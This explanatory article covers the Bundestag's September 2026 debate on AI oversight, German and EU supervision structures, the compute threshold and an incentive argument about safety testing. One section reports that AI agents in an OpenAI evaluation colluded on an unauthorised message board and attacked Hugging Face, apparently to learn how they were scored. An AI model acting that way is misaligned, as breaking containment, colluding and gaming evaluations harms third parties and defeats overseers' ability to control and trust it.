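# The Bundestag's call for stronger AI oversight, September 2026

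## What happened in the Bundestag on 25 September 2026

On Friday 25 September 2026 the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, debated how the state should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), at the request of the Greens, an opposition party. Members from governing and opposition parties spoke about the dangers of AI. Some wanted effective supervision, and the Greens' speaker also wanted international safety standards and a large European fund to make the continent less dependent on others. The Bundestag passed no resolution, because the rules for this kind of debate do not allow one. News agencies reported that evening that deputies had called for more control over AI, but they were combining the views of individual speakers, who did not all want the same thing.

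Germany was already subject to the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places duties on those who develop and use AI systems and has member states name the authorities that apply much of it. *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the parliament's website, lists the federal government's bill to implement the Act on the Bundestag's agenda for 11 June. The next day's agenda set aside an hour for a motion from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) calling for a national effort to make Germany a digital leader, according to *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (Hausding, 2026). The Greens were therefore raising a subject that members had discussed before the summer, and their focus was safety.

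### Groups, motions and topical debates

Members of the Bundestag work in parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*). A group needs at least five per cent of all members, who must come from one party or from parties that never stand against each other. The second possibility exists because of the Christian Democrats. The CSU stands for election only in Bavaria and the CDU only in the rest of the country, but in parliament they sit as one group, CDU/CSU. Many of the rights that matter in daily business, such as tabling a motion or demanding a debate, belong to groups, and a single member has few of them.

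The present Bundestag, elected in February 2025, has 630 seats. CDU/CSU won 208, the AfD 152, the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, the Greens 85 and the left-wing party Die Linke 64. The remaining seat went to the SSW, which represents the Danish and Frisian minorities in the far north and is too small to form a group. These figures may have shifted by a seat or so since then as members left their groups. CDU/CSU and SPD formed a coalition government under Chancellor Friedrich Merz in May 2025. Together they won 328 seats, twelve more than they need for a majority of all members. The Greens hold fewer than one seat in seven, so their proposals fail unless the coalition supports them.

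They can still put a subject on the agenda in two main ways. One is a motion (*Antrag*), a text on which the Bundestag votes. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues 2026), the Greens' motion of 2 July on the European AI industry, has the usual form. It opens with a set phrase inviting the Bundestag to resolve what follows, then sets out the findings that the house would adopt as its own. Most motions then list requests to the government. Members typically debate a motion once, send it to a committee, and vote after the committee has made its recommendation, which may take months. Unlike a bill, a motion does not create law. By adopting one, the Bundestag tells the government what it wants, but the government is not legally required to act.

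The other way is a topical debate (*Aktuelle Stunde*), which the Greens chose for 25 September. A group can demand one on a matter of current interest without writing a text or getting the majority's consent. Speakers get about five minutes each, and the whole debate lasts about an hour, not counting the government's speaking time. Members cannot table motions on the substance during the debate, so it ends without a vote. The format suits an opposition that wants attention quickly, but it leaves little room for detail. In five minutes a speaker can name a new authority or a fund, but can hardly say what powers the authority would have or who would pay into the fund.

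Opposition groups often use topical debates to embarrass the government, but this one seems to have been friendlier. According to a photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), speakers from several groups thanked the Greens for putting AI regulation on the agenda. Five weeks later the Greens tabled a motion on AI safety, number 21/8810, which is a slower procedure but, unlike the September debate, can eventually lead to a vote. The Bundestag scheduled a half-hour first debate on the motion for 13 November, with referral to committee to follow, as Hausding wrote in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

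### What the speakers said

The most detailed news report of the speeches is *Депутаты бундестага призвали усилить контроль за ИИ* (2026), published in Russian by ПРАЙМ (Prime), an economic news agency belonging to the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya. The report is short and dry, and it relays an account the Bundestag published on its own website. State ownership would be a reason for caution if the agency had added commentary. Translation is a greater problem, because the speakers' words went from German into Russian and then into the English given here, so their general sense is more reliable than any particular phrase.

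Franziska Brantner, co-chair of the Green party, made the most demands and the most concrete ones. She said that "we need international safety standards and international supervision of AI", and that countries could create them by working together. She asked the German government for a plan to protect the country against threats from AI, and for a supervisory body able to deal with the developers as an equal. The Russian wording probably translates *auf Augenhöhe* ("at eye level"), a common phrase in German politics. She may have meant legal powers over the companies, staff who understand the models as well as the companies' own engineers do, or both. She also said the European Union should set up a joint AI fund of at least €100 billion for the coming years, so that European countries could become independent in this field.

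The German government could meet only some of these demands without other countries. It could draw up a protection plan by itself and set up a new authority with the coalition's votes. It would need other EU member states for the fund, and international supervision would require the agreement of countries outside the EU, presumably including those where the leading developers are based.

Johannes Schätzl spoke for the SPD, one of the two governing groups. He argued that part of the danger comes from a wrong market incentive, because companies compete to develop the most powerful models while thorough safety checks cost money. This was the only reported contribution that offered a cause for the danger. It lends some support to regulation, since a company that voluntarily tests at length bears a cost its rivals can avoid, but ПРАЙМ did not report him proposing a particular remedy.

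Marvin Schulz, for CDU/CSU, said that the Bundestag must do everything it can to protect people from possible threats from AI and must keep German AI law up to date. He called for effective supervision and said the first steps towards it had already been taken, probably referring to the implementing act, the main piece of AI legislation to come before the Bundestag that year. If so, Schulz, as a member of the majority, might already be satisfied with a government that carried out the existing plans competently. Brantner also called for supervision, but she was asking the government for a body that did not yet exist. Ralph Brinkhaus, a CDU politician in Schulz's group who works on digital policy, had called for worldwide AI standards earlier in the month, according to *Politiker fordern weltweite Standards für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

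Ruben Rupp spoke for the AfD, and the only reported part of his speech is his statement that the use of AI carries risks. ПРАЙМ describes Schätzl as "supporting" him on this point, but that may only be the reporter's way of linking the two speeches. The other groups keep their distance from the AfD as a matter of policy, and Schätzl could agree that AI is risky without endorsing Rupp.

Rupp had already raised the subject in 2025, when he and other AfD members sent the government written questions about AI systems that act on their own and about the supervision of AI safety research. The government's reply, Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), reprints their introduction, in which they wrote that fundamental risks were no longer merely theoretical and were already becoming visible in experiments. Such questions oblige the government to explain what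 it is doing but do not commit the group asking them to any policy.

The AfD's motions have mostly called for Germany to use more AI. One of them, "Secure Germany's borders effectively – introduce AI border protection now" (21/6822), was on the agenda the same day as the topical debate. It proposed what the group called a technology-based concept for guarding the frontier, as Hausding reported in *Forderung nach Einführung eines KI-Grenzschutzes* (2026). The Greens' motion of 2 July is number 21/6825, so the AfD's motion probably dates from about the same time, some twelve weeks before its first debate, including the summer recess. Because the motion was about using AI for border control, supporting it is not evidence that a member also supports stronger oversight of AI, the subject of the topical debate, though a member can consistently want both.

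The Russian report also includes no speaker from Die Linke or the government. As a parliamentary group, Die Linke would normally have had a speaker. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) had set out its position in March in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, which asked the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously. The title emphasises applications and society, whereas Brantner and Schätzl talked about the developers of the models. The government very likely spoke as well, because the index terms attached to the version of *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) on the German portal freenet include the digital ministry, its minister Karsten Wildberger and the title of parliamentary state secretary, a junior minister who often stands in for the minister in such debates. On another occasion, in a speech on the AI Act published by the Bundesregierung,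 the ministry's speaker called AI an opportunity, perhaps the country's greatest, and said that Germans must build AI themselves and not merely buy it.

### Danger, supervision and independence

The headlines combined three positions that a politician can hold separately. The first is that AI is dangerous, which a member can say without concluding anything about what the state should do. The second is support for supervision, meaning that some authority checks what developers or users do. The third is support for independence from foreign suppliers, which German politicians call digital sovereignty. This last position largely concerns money and industry, and someone who thought AI perfectly safe could still hold it. The speeches, as ПРАЙМ reported them, divide as follows.

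| Speaker | Group | Spoke of danger | Asked for supervision | Asked for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franziska Brantner | Greens (opposition) | Yes | Yes: a new German body, and international supervision | Yes: a European fund of at least €100 billion |
| Johannes Schätzl | SPD (governing) | Yes: a wrong market incentive | Not expressly | Not reported |
| Marvin Schulz | CDU/CSU (governing) | Yes | Yes: "effective" supervision, with first steps already taken | Not reported |
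| Ruben Rupp | AfD (opposition) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

All four speakers mentioned danger. Two explicitly asked for supervision, and a third gave a reason for it. Only Brantner asked for independence. However, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), from the German wire service dpa-AFX, begins by saying that members of various groups wanted more safety and more independence in AI. If that is right, at least one speaker from another group also asked for independence, plausibly someone on the government's side, since the ministry talked about building AI at home. Short reports of an hour's debate leave a great deal out, so a blank in the table is weak evidence that a speaker didn't raise a point.

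Besides control, the debate probably also covered whether the state was already getting in developers' way. The Rhein-Zeitung's summary pairs the question of whether developers in Germany have enough *Beinfreiheit* (legroom) with the question of what has become of the state's promise to protect people. The first is a common complaint among those who find the rules too tight.

"Deputies call for stronger oversight" is still a fair headline if "deputies" means some deputies. It fits Brantner fully, Schulz if "stronger" can mean finishing what the coalition had begun, and Schätzl by implication. It does not fit Rupp, who is reported as saying that there were risks but not as asking anyone to supervise them. "The Bundestag calls for stronger oversight" would be wrong. The two governing groups had enough votes to pass such a call as a resolution on another day, but their speakers had committed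 themselves only to an account of what is wrong with the market and to supervision that works, which was less than Brantner had committed to.

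## Who already supervises AI in Germany

When Marvin Schulz told the Bundestag in September that the first steps towards effective supervision had been taken, the German law naming AI supervisors had been in force for about eight weeks. The rules those supervisors apply are older and come from the European Union's AI Act, which distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network itself. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its website and app, or a program that ranks job applications. German authorities check systems, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises the general-purpose models on which many systems run. This division limits what a German government can do when asked to supervise the developers.

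### Four levels of risk for AI systems

The Act classifies AI systems by their use. It bans some uses, including rating people by their social behaviour and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. These bans have applied since February 2025.

The next level is high risk. Some systems belong here because they are used in a field listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit checks, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Others belong here because they are part of a product that already needs a safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep documentation and logs, and make sure that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets the rules. In most Annex III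 fields, the provider does this without an outside examiner.

The Act also sets lighter transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image, sound and text generators must mark the output as artificial. The Act sets almost no duties for other AI systems, such as spam filters and video game opponents.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. In its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick attributes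 the delay partly to the lack of finished technical standards. Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless they are later substantially modified, which gives providers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of when they reach the market.

The same regulation tightened the rules in one area by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover purpose-built "nudifier" apps and, as Orrick explains, systems whose providers could foresee such output and took no reasonable precautions against it. On the day of the September debate, the original bans and most of the openness rules applied, but the largest block of duties for systems was more than a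 year away.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, Chapter V, because grading by use does not work for a model that can draft a contract, write computer code and explain a chemical process. The chapter applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether they are based "within the Union or in a third country" (Article 2, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

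Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not fulfil the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

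The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. The provider must assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Providers do the testing, though they may hire outsiders, and the Act does not require them to get a state body's approval before releasing a model.

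The Commission, acting through the AI Office, checks models afterwards. It can demand documents and information, and can examine the model if these are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 92 it may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code", according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

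These powers were new in September. The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. None of the eight Omnibus changes that Orrick lists postpones these dates. The detailed procedures for examining models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. When the Greens' topical debate took place, the Commission had been able to fine model providers for less than eight weeks, which was too short a time to show whether European supervision works.

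### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A model counts as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. The law presumes systemic risk if training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this.

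Outsiders can estimate on which side of the line a model falls. The usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

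A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the threshold, which a model trained on the same data would reach at about 111 billion parameters. With 200 billion parameters, the figure doubles to 1.8 × 10^25, and the extra duties apply. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same data.

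The threshold works well as long as more capable models also need more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this. He wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that his company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still exceed the European threshold of 10^25 several times over, so his figures do not show that any leading model has fallen below it. But the margin is at most a factor of ten. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a capability that needs 10^26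 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's best without triggering the presumption.

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. When designating a model, the Commission may consider benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how many people and businesses use it. But someone has to notice the model first. A company can calculate its own training operations and report them, but to designate a model based on its capability, an authority or experts working for it must test models that nobody was obliged to report. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of his company's training computation have typically been too high, so outside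 estimates are a poor substitute for information from the developer. If he is right about algorithms, supervisors will depend more and more on their own ability to examine models.

### What the German act adds

EU countries had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany was almost a year late. Its implementing act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day. The central authority is the Federal Network Agency, previously known mainly for regulating telecommunications, energy, post and railways.

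The main alternative to the Federal Network Agency was the data protection authorities. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a large German foundation, compared the two and recommended the agency if the federal government wanted AI supervision to resemble product and business regulation. It argued that giving the task to the federal data protection commissioner would not have put AI and data protection under one supervisor, because state commissioners supervise most private companies' handling of data. It also saw a possible conflict between supervising AI and the data protection authorities' existing task of protecting people's fundamental rights over their data.

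The Federal Network Agency supervises every AI system that the act does not assign to another body. The exceptions are numerous.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | Federal Network Agency |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | The authority that already checks the product |
| AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks and insurers | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, in most cases |
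| High-risk systems for policing, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| Systems used by state and local public bodies, including state police | Authorities designated under state law |
| AI that media services use for journalism or advertising | Authorities designated under state law |

The independent chamber oversees the uses of AI in which the state has the most power over people. Its members are the Federal Network Agency's president and two vice-presidents, who may not take instructions in this role. They must report to the Bundestag every year, starting with a report on 2026. The first report may contain little, because the high-risk rules the chamber is meant to enforce do not start until December 2027.

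The act has a more unusual rule for federal tax offices. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that such an office is breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The agency can set the ministry a deadline. If the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over responsibility for the case and so supervises its own administration.

The authorities have the usual powers of EU market surveillance over companies. They can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, take a system apart to see how it works, and order a provider to correct it or take it off the market. The Bundesgesetzblatt also allows them to run some checks remotely through programming interfaces and bring in outside specialists for technical work. The AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a forbidden practice, and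 up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The German act adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser failures, such as withholding documents from an authority. Public bodies pay no fines, though the authorities can still find them in breach.

The Federal Network Agency must also help companies to comply. It runs a coordination and competence centre for the other authorities, a complaints office for the public, and at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where firms can try out new systems. A company that wants to test a high-risk system outside the sandbox must submit a plan. If it receives no reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved under the act.

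The cost is modest for the size of the task. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), the independent council that checks the cost of German bills, put the annual expense at about €15.9 million for the federal government and €33.1 million for the states. In the first debate on the bill, Robin Jünger of the AfD complained about bureaucracy and counted 43 new federal posts, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). The duties run from answering complaints to coordinating more than twenty authorities, and 43 people would be a small staff if they were also expected to examine the most powerful models.

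### The March debate

The cabinet had adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reports, and the Bundestag first debated it on 20 March. Most members talked about the AI Act's rules, although they could not change the duties it imposes, which apply directly in every EU country. Johannes Schätzl of the SPD told them that the bill dealt only with the banal question of who enforces the rules and how.

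Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, defended the bill as deliberately plain. He wanted no new "AI super-authority" and said companies would keep the supervisors they already knew. Speakers for CDU/CSU agreed and put the opportunities first. Schulz said the only great danger of AI was leaving it to others, and his colleague Hansjörg Durz complained that Germans talked too often about the risks. Ralph Brinkhaus, the last speaker, was more cautious. He wondered whether people might become the tools of AI, and rejected doing without regulation. Six months later, Schulz was calling for protection against possible threats from AI. This is compatible with his earlier statement, but his emphasis had clearly shifted.

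The SPD put more weight on protection. Carolin Wagner cited a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted independent bodies to test AI systems. Schätzl said that whether supervision works in practice matters more than who is formally responsible.

The AfD opposed both the bill and the AI Act behind it. Jünger said that the same authorities would decide what counts as risky, check compliance and punish breaches, and that a government serious about change would have done only the minimum EU law requires. In his speech, Ruben Rupp was less sweeping than his group's general line and accepted that AI needs some risk management. He wanted national rules that respond to harm instead of trying to prevent it, with exemptions for small firms and perhaps requirements that depend on a company's turnover or number of users. His later statement, in September, that AI carries risks therefore did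 not contradict his opposition to the Act. However, requirements based on number of users would miss a model that is dangerous before many people use it.

Franziska Brantner of the Greens called the Act "our first line of defence" against the power of American technology companies. Her party colleague Rebecca Lenhard said an advisory council and a public register of the AI that government offices use were missing. Lenhard welcomed the choice of the Federal Network Agency but warned that it would become a bottleneck without enough staff.

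Die Linke found the Act itself too weak. The Bundestag debated its motion on social risks, number 21/4758, together with the bill. Sonja Lemke, who presented the motion, said that the Act would remain toothless if nobody could enforce it, and that companies' own assessments and risk reports were not enough. She demanded openness about algorithms and especially training data, because prejudices in the data reappear in the system's decisions, for instance about welfare claims. She also wanted payment for writers and artists whose work is used in training, and raised the low pay of data labellers in Kenya and AI's electricity use. A second motion, 21/4759, was against automated biometric recognition in public places. Lemke also attacked the government for supporting the postponement of the high-risk rules while presenting a bill to enforce them. Her criticism was fair on the timing, as the Omnibus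 later confirmed, although the government could answer that rules are hard to follow without technical standards. The Bundestag sent both motions to committee along with the bill.

### Federal or state enforcement

The sharpest practical dispute was over the role of the states, which normally carry out federal laws with their own authorities. The bill kept this arrangement for state bodies, media and many products. Brantner called the result a patchwork of 16 states with 16 ways of applying the law, and compared it with the data protection rules, which German authorities have long interpreted in different ways. Jünger, who agreed with her on little else, called out that she was right. Wildberger, who spoke first, had already said that more centralisation might look natural to administrators but had to respect the constitution.

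On 27 March the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, asked for an amendment that would have made the Federal Network Agency responsible for supervising AI in regulated products, according to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The states probably wanted this partly because they were to bear about two thirds of the yearly cost. DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of commerce, found the division of tasks partly unclear and said that a company must be able to see quickly which authority is responsible for it.

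The Bundestag did not adopt the Bundesrat's change. The coalition instead offered a joint committee of federal and state authorities, intended to keep their interpretations consistent. The committee may help with general questions, but a company that sells AI for medical devices and for banks will still deal with several supervisors.

### From committee to law

Three days after the first debate, the digital committee heard ten experts, including the federal data protection commissioner and the heads of the Federal Network Agency and the federal cybersecurity office. It finished its work on 10 June. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records how the parliamentary groups voted on the four texts before them.

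| Text | CDU/CSU | SPD | AfD | Greens | Die Linke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's amendments to the bill | For | For | Against | Abstained | For |
| Bill as amended | For | For | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Coalition's accompanying resolution | For | For | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Greens' resolution | Against | Against | Against | For | For |

The AfD and the Greens both rejected the bill. The AfD objected to a swollen bureaucracy spread over six federal and sixteen state authorities. The Greens considered supervision too weak, with too few resources and no truly independent control. They also blamed the government for the delay and said they had called on it to act in October 2025, presumably referring to motion 21/2349. Die Linke welcomed the new structures in principle but abstained because the same people head the independent chamber and the Federal Network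 Agency, and it doubted that this would meet the AI Act's independence requirement. The rule against instructions addresses part of that objection, but the chamber's three members still run an agency that has many other dealings with the government.

CDU/CSU praised the use of existing structures, and the SPD pointed to improvements made in committee. The Federal Network Agency's centre may now offer training and advice on testing without being asked. The government must review the new structure within 18 months and again within three years. The first review is due by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the Annex III rules begin to apply, so it will contain little evidence of how well the authorities enforce them.

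The Greens' rejected resolution had 21 points, including calls for more staff, a chamber outside the Federal Network Agency's leadership, deadlines for handling complaints, and a ban on biometric identification in public spaces. It did not call for a state body to test the most powerful models. The closest point was a request to search complaints for patterns that might reveal systemic risks. Brantner's September demand therefore went beyond what the coalition had voted down in June.

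The Bundestag passed the committee's version of the bill on 11 June, and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). An attempt to call in the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate disputed bills, had failed, according to Pappelbaum's trade press report *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026).

### Where German supervision stops

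The German act's opening clause limits it to AI systems. In its notes on the bill, the Bundestag's committee lists the parts of the AI Act that German authorities enforce: the bans, the high-risk rules, the transparency rules, and the monitoring of systems after sale. The list omits Chapter V, on general-purpose models, because the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce it.

Two days before the German act took effect, the Omnibus shifted more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now also generally supervises AI systems that a company or its group has built on its own general-purpose model. The amended text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* page, makes the office "exclusively competent" for them. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A 2024 recital, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), already placed supervision at EU level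 where the model and system come from the same provider, to avoid two authorities doing the same work.

If a software firm in Hamburg builds a recruitment program on a model it rents from an American developer, the Federal Network Agency supervises the program and the AI Office supervises the model. If the American developer sells its own recruitment program based on the same model, the AI Office supervises both. The same applies to the best-known chatbots, since the companies that offer them also developed the models. If a German authority investigating the Hamburg firm's program cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it, but it cannot compel the developer to provide it.

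More money and staff for the Federal Network Agency would therefore improve the supervision of recruitment software and credit checks, but would not give Germany authority over the companies that Brantner and Schätzl were discussing. Germany would gain that authority only if the EU shared the AI Office's powers with its member states. Otherwise, a German body could examine a model only with its developer's cooperation, on the AI Office's behalf, or with the same access as any other user.

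## Does competition discourage safety testing?

Germany's lack of authority over model developers would matter less if the developers tested their models thoroughly on their own initiative. Johannes Schätzl's argument about a wrong market incentive gives a reason to doubt that they do. Economists have long made the same kind of argument about pollution. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Companies compete to build the most powerful model, and whoever is ahead earns more.
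2. Thorough safety checks cost money and time, so a company that tests at length falls behind one that does not.
3. Part of the harm from a badly tested model falls on people other than its developer.
4. A company that weighs only its own costs and losses will therefore test too little, and the state must require the rest.

ПРАЙМ reported only the first two points. Schätzl would also need the third to reach the conclusion, because a company that bore all the harm itself would have good reason to test without any law.

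Safety testing probably burdens developers more through the time it takes than the money it requires. If a model leads its field for four months before a rival overtakes it, one extra month of testing uses up a quarter of that period, even if the testing is inexpensive.

### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell rival models and share revenue of 20. Testing costs each firm 2. If both test, or neither does, they split the revenue equally. If only one skips testing, it releases its model sooner and takes 14, leaving 6 for the other. Each firm that skips testing also exposes both firms to an expected loss of 2.5, because an accident with one model makes customers distrust the whole industry. An expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability, so 2.5 could be a 5 per cent chance of losing 50.

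The table gives the profits, with firm A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8 and 8 | 1.5 and 11.5 |
| A skips | 11.5 and 1.5 | 5 and 5 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 11.5 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1.5 by testing and 5 by skipping. A earns 3.5 more by skipping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore skip and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

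A firm that skips testing gains 3.5. It earns 4 in extra revenue and saves 2 on testing, but expects to lose 2.5 through its own carelessness. That carelessness also causes an expected loss of 2.5 for the rival, which the firm has no reason to count. A penalty of more than 3.5 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

That figure assumes that the authority catches every offender. If it catches only one skipped test in four, the fine has to exceed 14, the skipping firm's entire revenue. The AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, which here would be 0.42. The numbers are invented, and testing probably takes a far smaller share of a big developer's revenue than the fifth assumed here. Even so, the Commission's power to take a model off the market may well deter companies more than its fines do.

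The example also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each skipped test costs each firm only 0.5, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. Two firms that both skip testing then earn 9 each, more than the 8 they would earn if both tested. If competition law allowed a binding agreement to test, firms would gain from one when accidents mainly hurt the industry. But when most of the harm falls on others, the firms would rather agree not to test, and only someone acting for the public would want a testing rule.

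### Harm to outsiders: the break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 bears on the third premise. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, some of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

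The attack on Hugging Face supports the third premise, because Hugging Face had no part in deciding how securely OpenAI ran its evaluation. The attack is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because it happened during a test rather than as a result of skipping one. Showing that competition was to blame would require knowing why OpenAI did not isolate its agents better, and whether it had rejected a safer arrangement as too slow or expensive.

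The case shows that counting tests is a poor way to measure safety. A developer must also contain the model while testing it, and a company in a hurry can cut spending on containment. A law that required a test only before a model went on sale would not have prevented this break-in. When agents try to find out how an evaluation is scored, a good result may show only that they succeeded.

The Greens held their debate about two months after the break-in. ПРАЙМ's account names no incident in any of the four speeches, so it doesn't support the idea that the break-in prompted the debate. The dpa-AFX story, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, presents the members' demands as a response to the rapid development of new AI applications. The index terms on freenet's copy of the story include *Vorfall* (incident), so a speaker may well have mentioned one, but the term could refer to many things besides Hugging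 Face.

### Customers and courts

One objection to Schätzl is that careless developers also lose business. Banks and hospitals will ask how a developer tested its AI model before they buy it, and they will avoid companies known for accidents. In the example, a firm gains 4 in revenue by skipping the test. If customers cared enough about testing to cut that gain below 0.5, both firms would test without any law.

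This works better for faults that hurt the customer, such as wrong answers or leaked data, than for the dangers the Bundestag was discussing. A hospital has little commercial reason to ask whether criminals could use the same model to attack a power company. Customers can also see how capable a model is on the day it comes out, but they may not learn how well its developer tested it until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

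Liability could fill part of this gap by making developers pay for harm to others, but it would have to be quite broad. Suppose a firm that skips the test bears its own expected loss and must also pay for its rival's, which is 2.5. It still gains 1 by skipping, because a court would not normally make it compensate the rival for customers it won by being faster. The firm will test only if it must also compensate outsiders for an expected loss of more than 1.

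European law is moving partly in this direction. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which makers of defective software, including AI, must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves negligence. The directive protects private individuals who suffer injury, property damage or data loss, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

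California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If California wins, other developers will have a new financial reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, while developers release new models every few months. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

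### What became of the voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before release and to define an intolerable level of risk. If they could not keep a model below that level, they would not develop or release it. No authority could punish a company for breaking these commitments, so whether companies kept them is a fair test of how they behave under competition alone.

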